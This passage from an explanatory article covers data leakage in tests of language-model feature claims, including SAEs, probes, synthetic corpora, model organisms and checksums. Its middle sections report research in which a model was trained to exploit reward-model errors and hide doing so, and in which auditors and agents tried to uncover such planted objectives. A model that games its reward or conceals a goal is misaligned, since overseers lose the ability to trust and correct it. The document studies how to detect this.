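# Controlled synthetic corpora and data-overlap audits for claims about language-model features

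## What is a claim about a feature, and how can data leak into its test?

A feature claim is a statement that an identifiable part of a language model's internal activity represents a concept. A researcher might claim that one direction marks French text, or that one unit activates when a speaker lies. Such claims matter to people who want to monitor or adjust a model through its internal activity. The usual test is to collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on them, and check whether the feature distinguishes the two groups. However, a high score is weak evidence for the claim if information about the answers had already influenced the model, the feature or the choice of feature.

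There appears to be no single published standard for auditing the data behind such claims, so auditors have to combine methods from separate work on interpretability, contaminated benchmarks and reproducibility in science.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of entries long. These numbers are the model's activations, and each list is a vector in a space with one dimension per entry.

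Neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked instead for directions in the activation space. On their account, an activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few features: x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. They left open whether networks actually consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

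A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these directions from unlabelled activations. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation as x̂ = Vz + b. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Each entry of z is a latent, a candidate feature, and the matching column of V is its direction. An SAE can have millions of latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. The latents have no assigned meanings until a person or another language model names them after training, often by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

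Two simpler tools start from labelled texts. A difference-in-means vector is the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it, w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), and the dot product h·w scores any new activation h. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. Training a linear probe adjusts w until sigmoid(h·w), a number between 0 and 1, is close to the correct label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with SAE latents on synthetic text with known labels, and the difference-in-means vector detected concepts better than the latents did.

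The common measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose AUROC in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. They also point out a fundamental difficulty in the subject, which is that no ground truth exists for the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check a latent's name against a known answer.

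### A latent called "deception"

Suppose a team has a chat model and an SAE with 16,384 latents. It uses a second model to write 500 short dialogues, half in which one speaker deceives another and half in which everyone is honest. The team compares each latent's average activation on the deceptive and honest texts in 400 of the dialogues, and latent 7,041 shows the largest gap. Someone reads the passages where this latent activates most strongly and names it "deception". Its activation separates the deceptive from the honest texts in the remaining 100 dialogues, 50 of each kind, with an AUROC of 0.93. The team then claims that latent 7,041 represents deception.

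Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used much the same contrast to pick out "reasoning" latents, keeping the top 100 each time. They then inserted a few of the tokens associated with these latents into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fired anyway, depending on the model, layer and dataset, and no latent passed all of their tests. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features from Google's Gemma-2-27B with the model's ordinary activations. The SAE features mostly did as well or slightly worse at separating lies from honest answers, with some gains where lying was mixed up with harmful requests. A deception latent could still exist, but these results mean that a score of 0.93 needs explaining before anyone accepts the label.

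### Where the data comes in

Data enters at four stages: training the model, training the SAE on the model's activations, selecting and naming a latent, and testing that latent. Any two stages can share material, so overlap can occur between six pairs of stages.

| Stages that share material | What it would look like for latent 7,041 |
|---|---|
| Model training and SAE training | Developers tuned the model on thousands of "crooked salesman" scripts, and the SAE learned from activations on the same scripts. A latent forms for the script. |
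| Model training and selection | The deceptive dialogues in the selection set retell famous con-artist scenes that the model met many times in training. The ranking favours a latent for well-known stories. |
| Model training and testing | The 50 deceptive test dialogues come from a public benchmark in the training data, and the 50 honest ones are new. The latent separates familiar text from unfamiliar. |
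| SAE training and selection | The SAE learned from the 400 selection dialogues. Some latents fit their particular phrasing, and the ranking finds those latents. |
| SAE training and testing | The SAE learned from the 100 test dialogues, so the latent separates them better than it would separate fresh ones. |
| Selection and testing | The team ranked latents on all 500 dialogues and then reported the score on 100 of them, or read the test dialogues before settling on a name. |

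These overlaps are not equally serious. Overlap between model training and SAE training is normal, and it leaks no test answers unless the test draws on the same scripts. The effect of overlap between the test and SAE training depends largely on how much of the SAE's training data is shared. An SAE sees no labels, and 100 dialogues among the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used could hardly shape a latent. The risk is greater when the SAE trains only on the study's own texts. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) had GPT-4 write 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, ran the small model DistilGPT-2 on them, and trained its SAEs on the resulting activations. If GPT-4 has a habitual way of phrasing deliberate falsehoods, there was a good chance of the SAEs devoting a latent to that phrasing.

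Sharing data between selection and testing does the most damage, because the best of many latents can score well by chance. Suppose the team had skipped the selection set and taken the latent with the highest AUROC on the 100 test dialogues. Suppose also that no latent had anything to do with deception, and that their scores behaved like independent random numbers. With 50 dialogues in each class, each latent's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The highest of 16,384 such values would typically be about 0.73, four standard deviations above 0.5, so a latent unrelated to deception would look like a respectable detector.

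One of Gao and colleagues' measures records the best result that any latent achieves on each of 61 labelled tasks. This is a fair way to grade a whole dictionary, but it overstates how well the winning latent performs. Kantamneni and colleagues warn against the same mistake with SAEs, where a researcher tries many and reports the one with the best test score. In their main comparison, they chose between methods on separate validation data.

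Contamination means that evaluation material was in the model's own training data. Leakage is broader and includes every route by which test answers reach the thing under test or the people selecting it. On an ordinary benchmark, a contaminated model may simply recall the answers, but contamination affects a feature claim less directly. If the deceptive and honest dialogues had appeared equally often in the model's training data, familiarity would not by itself help latent 7,041 tell them apart. Familiarity becomes a problem when it correlates with the label. A team that rules out contamination by writing new dialogues can still leak the test answers through the way it selects the latent.

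### From copied text to a researcher's choice

The data that leaks between two stages also varies. For example, the selection set might contain a dialogue in which Dana tells her landlord that she sent the rent on Friday, though she never sent it. The test set might contain an exact copy, a near-duplicate that changes Friday to Tuesday, or a paraphrase that keeps the lie but replaces almost every word. A search for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) can miss the paraphrase.

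Shared templates and people are harder to spot because no two texts need to match. The generator may have written forty dialogues about tenants in which the tenant always lies, or Dana may appear on both sides of the split and lie every time. A latent that responds to tenants, or to Dana, will then do very well. Surface cues can leak even when the dialogues share no story, since the deceptive ones may be longer or use the word "honestly" more often. Selecting a latent on the test data leaks the researcher's knowledge of which latent did well. Searching the files for overlap cannot find this leak, because no text moves between them.

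Most of these categories have a precedent in Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They sort leakage into eight types:

- no separate test set;
- pre-processing of training and test data together;
- feature selection on both;
- duplicates across the two;
- illegitimate predictors, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure;
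- test data from an earlier date than the training data;
- dependent samples, such as the same patient on both sides;
- a biased choice of test cases.

"Feature" in their list means an input variable, but choosing a latent on test data is the same error as choosing an input variable that way. Biased selection of test cases can also affect tests of latents. They mention an autism study that excluded borderline patients. A test of latent 7,041 would have the same bias if it included blatant lies but excluded half-truths.

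Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of these claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and those four were the only ones with errors. Once the errors were corrected, the advantage almost disappeared; in one paper it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. Interpretability is not on the list, possibly only because nobody has surveyed it.

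Kapoor and Narayanan proposed an information sheet of 21 questions, which researchers answer to argue that their result does not depend on leakage. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) followed with *REFORMS*, a broader checklist that 19 researchers agreed on. It has 32 items in eight modules, one of which covers leakage. It is probably the closest thing to a standard for checking claims about features for leakage, but its modules follow the steps of an ordinary prediction study, which has no separate stage for training an SAE or naming a latent.

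### Control tasks

In earlier work on a related problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own capacity to learn. Their main case was part-of-speech labelling. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

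On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorizing words. This relates to leakage because memorization helps only when the same words occur in training and test text. Hewitt and Liang note that, apart from lucky guesses, this overlap limits how high a probe can score on the control task.

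*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a fixed random label makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the control task is nothing like language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, although other evidence suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. This result cast doubt on the premise that only the probe, and never the model's representations, can account for success on a control task. Other papers changed the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measured how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and *Conditional probing* (2021) measured what the activations add beyond a baseline.

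Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them in a way that would suit the deception example. Its probes predicted whether a step in a model's written reasoning would lead to success, and earlier steps did so more often than later ones. To control for position, the researchers shuffled the labels among steps at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone could not explain their success.

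The team with latent 7,041 could shuffle its labels within each template, repeat the whole search for the best latent, and test that latent on held-out dialogues with shuffled labels. Any AUROC still above 0.5 would come from the templates or from chance.

### Detecting, representing and using

If no data leaked, the team's evidence supports the claim that latent 7,041 detects deception in dialogues like these, but the team made the stronger claim that it "represents" deception. Claims about features come in three grades of increasing strength. A feature detects a concept if its activation separates texts with the concept from texts without it, within a stated kind of text. The model represents the concept if the feature encodes the concept itself, not just something that accompanied it in those texts. The model uses the concept if its later computation depends on the feature, so that changing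 the feature changes what the model does.

A property can be detectable in a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't represent it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) could predict from a model's hidden states how well supported a medical claim was. But simple word statistics predicted this better, and the study concluded that its estimator was mainly picking up the vocabulary of the claims.

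Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If altering the activations also alters the refusals, the researcher may add that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than their evidence allows, and they attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Detecting a feature is also a poor guide to whether the model uses it, since *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective features often don't have the largest causal effect.

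Philosophers disagree about how the upper two grades, "uses" and "represents", relate. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. To meet the third criterion, latent 7,041 would have to be capable of firing on an honest speaker, and that firing would have to help explain the model's mistake about the speaker. On this view, establishing "represents" requires first establishing "uses". *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion about error and objects to tying representation to one task. The practical approach is to test "represents" with paraphrases and matched counterexamples,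 and "uses" with interventions.

Data can also leak into tests of interventions, since these need their own prompts and settings. Wu and colleagues scored steering (changing the model's output by pushing its activations along a direction) separately from detection. SAEs did worse than the simpler methods at steering too, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers choose the strength of the push, and one who tunes it on the test prompts is again selecting on the test data. Wu and colleagues therefore picked the strength on half of their instructions and reported results on the other half.

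## What does a controlled synthetic corpus offer that web text does not?

Separating selection from testing keeps a score from being inflated, but a test on web text still lacks ground truth for both the text's labels and the model's features. Suppose latent 7,041 fires on a web page where a car dealer praises a rusty hatchback. The page may not show whether the dealer is lying. Even if it did, nobody knows whether the model has a feature for deception, or which direction that feature would be.

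The team told its second model which speakers should lie, so each generated dialogue comes with a label, which is accurate if the model followed its instructions. The team can also vary one thing at a time, for example with pairs of stories that differ only in whether a character lies, whereas lies on web pages are mixed with sales talk, politics and gossip.

However good the text is, the features inside the model are still unknown. To know them too, researchers have to build more than the text. Some generate activations from a formula. Others train a small model whose units are easy to identify, or train a known fact or behaviour into an existing model.

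### Activations from a formula

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without text or a language model. Their program makes vectors that resemble activations by adding up directions that they have chosen:

x = Dᵀc + b

Here D is a table of 16,384 directions, each a unit vector of 768 numbers. The vector c records how strongly each feature is present and is mostly zeros, and b is a constant offset. The features have no real meanings, but suppose one stood for "animal" and another for "dog". If only those two were present, at strengths 5 and 4, the activation would be 5d(animal) + 4d(dog) + b. Activations in SynthSAEBench follow this sum exactly, while Bricken and colleagues proposed much the same sum as a rough description of real activations.

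To fill in c, the program draws a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature fires if its number passes a threshold, which is set so that the most common features fire in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. The program then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the 16,384 features, which form 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and siblings can't fire together, so "dog" would require "animal" and rule out "bird". About 34 features are active in an average sample.

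This many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, so they overlap slightly. This crowding is called superposition. Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

After training an SAE on these vectors, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true direction most similar to its own, then check whether the latent fires when the matching feature does. This avoids selecting on test data, because the match depends on directions rather than test scores, and the program can always generate new samples. But even a random direction would have a best match, with a similarity of about 0.15 by a rough calculation, so only matches well above that are informative. Comparisons with random baselines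 are useful for the same reason.

They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million vectors. Their main score was F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. The best SAEs scored about 0.88 out of 1.0. Logistic-regression probes, which were trained with labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs missed some information that a simple linear classifier could read. Letting more latents fire at once caught more of the true firings but added false ones. Making the features more correlated improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, probably because SAEs tend to merge correlated features into one latent.

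Some of the shortfall comes from the design. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, training rewards an SAE for combining several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio, arguing that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than the model has features. That seems reasonable, but the 0.88 doesn't show how an SAE with enough latents would perform.

The most useful result is about the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed the vectors better than any other type, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved and its matches got worse, because it was using the overlap between directions to reconstruct the vectors. Researchers had already seen this type of SAE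 reconstruct well and score badly on tests with a real model, but they couldn't find the cause there because they could neither look up the true directions nor vary how much they overlapped.

SynthSAEBench contains no text, so it can't test whether the label on latent 7,041 is accurate. It also assumes that every feature is a linear direction, and its numbers of features, correlations and trees are guesses about real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is fairly strong, although the features in a real model might be easier to recover than random directions. A good score would be much weaker evidence that an SAE works on a real model, because the model may not meet those assumptions.

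### Explanations that can be checked

Knowing what a text contains can also reveal a fault in a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in ordinary words. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as a round trip, scored by how closely the reconstructed activation resembles the original. The score does not depend on whether the explanation is true.

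In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested such explanations on text made by filling slots in two fixed templates, one for a story and one for a marketplace, so the content of every text was known exactly. Dingeto changed one claim in an explanation at a time, as one might replace "lamp" with "mirror", and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If it did, the reconstruction depended on that claim.

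In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended partly on false wording. The two models had developed what Dingeto calls private codes, in which a word like "mirror" might stand for a lamp. Their explanations still scored between 0.71 and 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The codes worked only between two models that had trained together. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's outputs, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 for the slots with codes, while true claims kept their effect.

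Dingeto also audited a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on web text. Its explanations scored 0.84, but the test detected the reconstruction's dependence on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The explanations mostly conveyed the gist of the text.

On web text, a reader can catch an explanation that misquotes the page, but it is harder to show that an explanation is wrong about what the model is computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call an explanation false even if it is implausible, such as one about dogs when the text is a baking recipe, because the true computation is unknown.

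### Small models trained on simple text

A model trained from scratch can process real sentences and still have known parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model with five layers and a width of 256 on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer of such a model contains a block called an MLP, which takes in an activation and computes something to add to it:

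MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

In their main model, each block has 8,192 neurons, and TopK keeps the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight columns of V_out, each multiplied by its neuron's value. Anyone can read those columns from the model's weights and can also see which eight neurons were active. An SAE trained on the block's output ought to recover the same columns.

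This gives a reference for the structure of the output but not for what the neurons mean, so Korznikov and colleagues had to measure that. They asked GPT-4o-mini to describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing. Among the neurons they inspected by hand, one fired on planning verbs, another on loud noises, and another on the moral at the end of a story.

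They then compared an SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. For each true column, they found the most similar vector that each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.23, so the SAE did better than chance but did not recover the model's own units. The SAE did not lack latents, since both tools had 8,192 with eight active at a time, the same as the real block.

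A transcoder has nearly the same form as the block it imitates, which may give it an unfair advantage. Korznikov and colleagues tried other sparsity levels and other ways of choosing the active latents, so that the match was no longer exact, and the transcoder still performed best every time. But it still resembles this unusual block more than it would resemble one in an ordinary model, so the size of its lead may not carry over.

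They also trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the 8,192 original neurons. Each new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original ones. One mixed body parts, time expressions, and verbs that follow "they". This kind of neuron makes real models hard to interpret, but here its components could be listed.

The limits come mainly from the model's size and the corpus's subject matter. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons capture grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions, but that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model this small. It might have a neuron for a child who fibs about a broken vase, but is unlikely to have one for a chatbot hiding its intentions from a user. They also trained all 35 models with the same random seed and data order, so the experiments do not show how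 much the neurons would change in another run.

### A model with a planted objective

To study behaviour that tiny models can't show, researchers take a capable model and give it a known behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). They call the result a model organism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used one in an auditing game, where teams tried to discover the model's hidden objective.

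Their organism was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. According to the documents, an Oxford study had found 52 errors in these scores, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, and even new errors described in a prompt. This was good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly.

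Four teams then investigated without being told any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to knowledge of errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the errors. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The data included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary pretraining text, with planted documents mixed in at a rate of 0.01%, or about 450 documents.

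| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Hours of work (total across researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Entered a prompt about an AI with concerning behaviours and inspected the active latents | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Catalogued odd behaviours, put them in a prompt and inspected the active latents | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Got the model to mention reward models and searched the data; a search for a repeated name worked slightly sooner | 6 (10) |
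| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find them | 14+ (70+) |

The first three teams succeeded, and Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The teams' times are less comparable than they look, so one person's success in 90 minutes with SAEs and an outside team's failure after 70 hours don't reliably show how much SAEs helped. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after a researcher in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California were awake. That researcher and anyone who had seen the solution became Team 1, so the fastest team was partly defined by its speed.

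Access to the data is a bigger problem. A latent usually gets its name from the texts that activate it most, so if those texts come from the training corpus, inspecting the latent also searches the corpus. Team 1's researcher found a latent for errors in reward models, and with it the planted documents. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, which uses a small model to find texts similar in meaning to a query, could have replaced Team 1's use of SAEs, although SAEs did better on some other prompts. Team 3 succeeded without SAEs.

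Comparing Team 4 with the others doesn't isolate the contribution of SAEs either, because Team 4 lacked the SAEs, the data, and the weights. No team had the weights and SAEs without the data.

### Auditing without the documents

AI agents can replay the same game under new conditions, whereas human teams, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, can't repeat it many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work such agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, but failed with one trained on a corpus without the planted documents. This is the overlap between SAE training and testing described in the first section, but with a much larger effect than 100 stray dialogues would have. The first SAE may have helped mainly because it was trained on the documents the agents were looking for.

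Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version of the test on the same organism. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text with no planted documents, then gave an agent different combinations of tools. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanation described this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the data. When agents could search only the pretraining corpus, plain search did well and the NLA added nothing, because agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

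The NLA result is better evidence for an interpretability tool than Team 1's success, but an explanation might come from information about chocolate and reward models already in the NLA's weights, and not from the activation. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the organism, which had learned from the planted documents. Starting from copies is legitimate, since an auditor with the model's weights could do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could infer things that an activation does not encode, and they found a substantial rate of false claims in its explanations.

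The choice of layer also relied on prior knowledge of the model. The researchers trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where previous research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model identified individual biases but not the reward model behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers without knowing which to trust.

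They did guard against contamination of the auditor, choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. Finding such an auditor will become harder as the materials spread. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the organism and its datasets. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) followed with AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. More models allow a broader test, but later auditing agents are more likely to have been trained on the answers.

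### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main objection to planted content is that it may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built on seven models. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted subject. At each of the first five tokens, they took the average difference between the two models' activations:

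δ = mean(h after fine-tuning) − mean(h before fine-tuning)

This resembles a difference-in-means vector, but it compares two models on the same texts. δ often revealed the planted subject, though it should have contained little of interest if fine-tuning had affected only that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

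Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send the models five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

They suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set shares a subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse for all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved for two of the models, as expected if the constant signal was interfering, and the result for the third was unclear.

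Finding a planted concept is therefore weaker evidence for a feature claim than it seems. A latent might stand out because the model represents the concept everywhere, which it would not do with a concept learned from varied text. The same doubt applies to the auditing game, because the model learned the planted documents in a separate stage of training on narrow material, even though they made up only 0.01% of the corpus that the teams searched.

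A generator can also introduce artifacts of its own. Team 3 saw the name Carlos Mendoza in one training sample, searched the pretraining text for it, and found a planted document about a different Carlos Mendoza. Marks and colleagues think that their models favour that name when inventing people. They doubt that the coincidence changed the outcome, since Team 3 was about to search for "reward model" anyway. Team 2 benefited from another artifact, a hidden-scratchpad label that should have been removed but remained in 44 of about 70,000 training conversations. In a test of latent 7,041, a favourite name or leftover label that appeared mostly in the deceptive dialogues could produce a high score even if the latent did not respond to deception.

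### Does mixing in ordinary text help?

To weaken the traces, Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 planted documents with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text from pretraining data. One ordinary sample for every ten planted documents already weakened the traces considerably. At equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but it also reduced some of the learning that the researchers wanted to study, so the weaker traces might just reflect weaker learning.

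In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that organisms in the same family showed the quirk about equally often. With few exceptions, each organism's rate was within six percentage points of that of its family's reference organism.

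Under these conditions, dilution did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The contrast with Minder and colleagues could mean that dilution works partly by weakening what the model learns, though the two studies also used different tools and training methods.

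The training method mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues tried working the quirk into the model's original preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. These organisms were nearly always among the hardest to interpret, both with oracles and with steering. Quirks were also harder to find, on average, in students, which are fresh models trained on an organism's answers. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in their students. One possible reason is that the students were trained only on another model's ordinary replies, not on the unnatural training documents. Perhaps unexpectedly, submarine organisms trained on synthetic data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on existing text.

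The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the figures may not hold for deception in a large model. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. They found after their experiments that a dataset they had used for dilution contained many duplicates, which an overlap audit would have shown beforehand.

They advise testing a tool on organisms made in several ways and reporting how strongly each one shows its behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, would also check that the organism has kept its general abilities and that its outputs and activations still look natural. Their own organisms had demographic biases in medical reasoning, and those made by preference training stayed closer to the original model than those trained on example answers. Even a natural-looking organism can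 only partly verify a feature claim, because its makers know what they taught it but not which direction or latent should represent it.

Researchers can occasionally also check a defect that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The NLA's explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data. Because the defect wasn't built for a test, the worry about artificially obvious content does not apply. But a single case can't show how often such guesses are wrong, and confirming this one required access to Anthropic's training data.

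## What does a pinned checksum prove, and what does it not prove?

The labels in a controlled corpus are correct for one version of its files. If the team rewrites twenty dialogues after seeing how latent 7,041 performs, the score no longer describes the corpus the team set out to use, and readers may have no way to tell. Pinning a file means recording its checksum, so that anyone can later recompute the value and compare the two to detect such changes.

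### From bytes to a checksum

Researchers usually use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. It takes a file of practically any length and returns 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The function pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It then starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in each block in turn, using 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits per block. The value left after the last block is the checksum.

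The same bytes always give the same checksum, and changing a single byte gives a checksum that looks unrelated. Some files must share a checksum, because there are more possible files than checksums, but no such pair is publicly known. Finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

Two files with the same SHA-256 value are almost certainly identical. A match helps a reader only if the team could not have changed the recorded value too, so the team should deposit that value somewhere with a reliable date, such as a public archive. Even then, a team could pin ten versions of its corpus and publish only the one that gave the best score.

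A checksum is computed from a file's bytes, and the same words can be stored as different bytes. The SHA-256 value of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with a line break after the word it begins 5891b5b5. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two invisible characters where Linux programs use one, so saving the dialogues on another computer can change the file's checksum without changing a word. Accented letters can also change the checksum, because "é" has two common encodings.

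To avoid false alarms, researchers often normalise text before hashing it, for example by converting all line endings to one form and reducing repeated spaces to one. In *GLAN-QnA-KR*, Kim (2026) normalised whitespace before comparing a synthetic Korean corpus with test questions.

However, the model reads the original text, and an extra line break may give it an extra token. If the generator had ended every deceptive dialogue with a blank line, latent 7,041 could score well by detecting blank lines, and a reader of the normalised text could not see why. It is safer to record the normalisation rules and two checksums, one for the exact file the model read and one for the normalised text.

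### What belongs in a manifest

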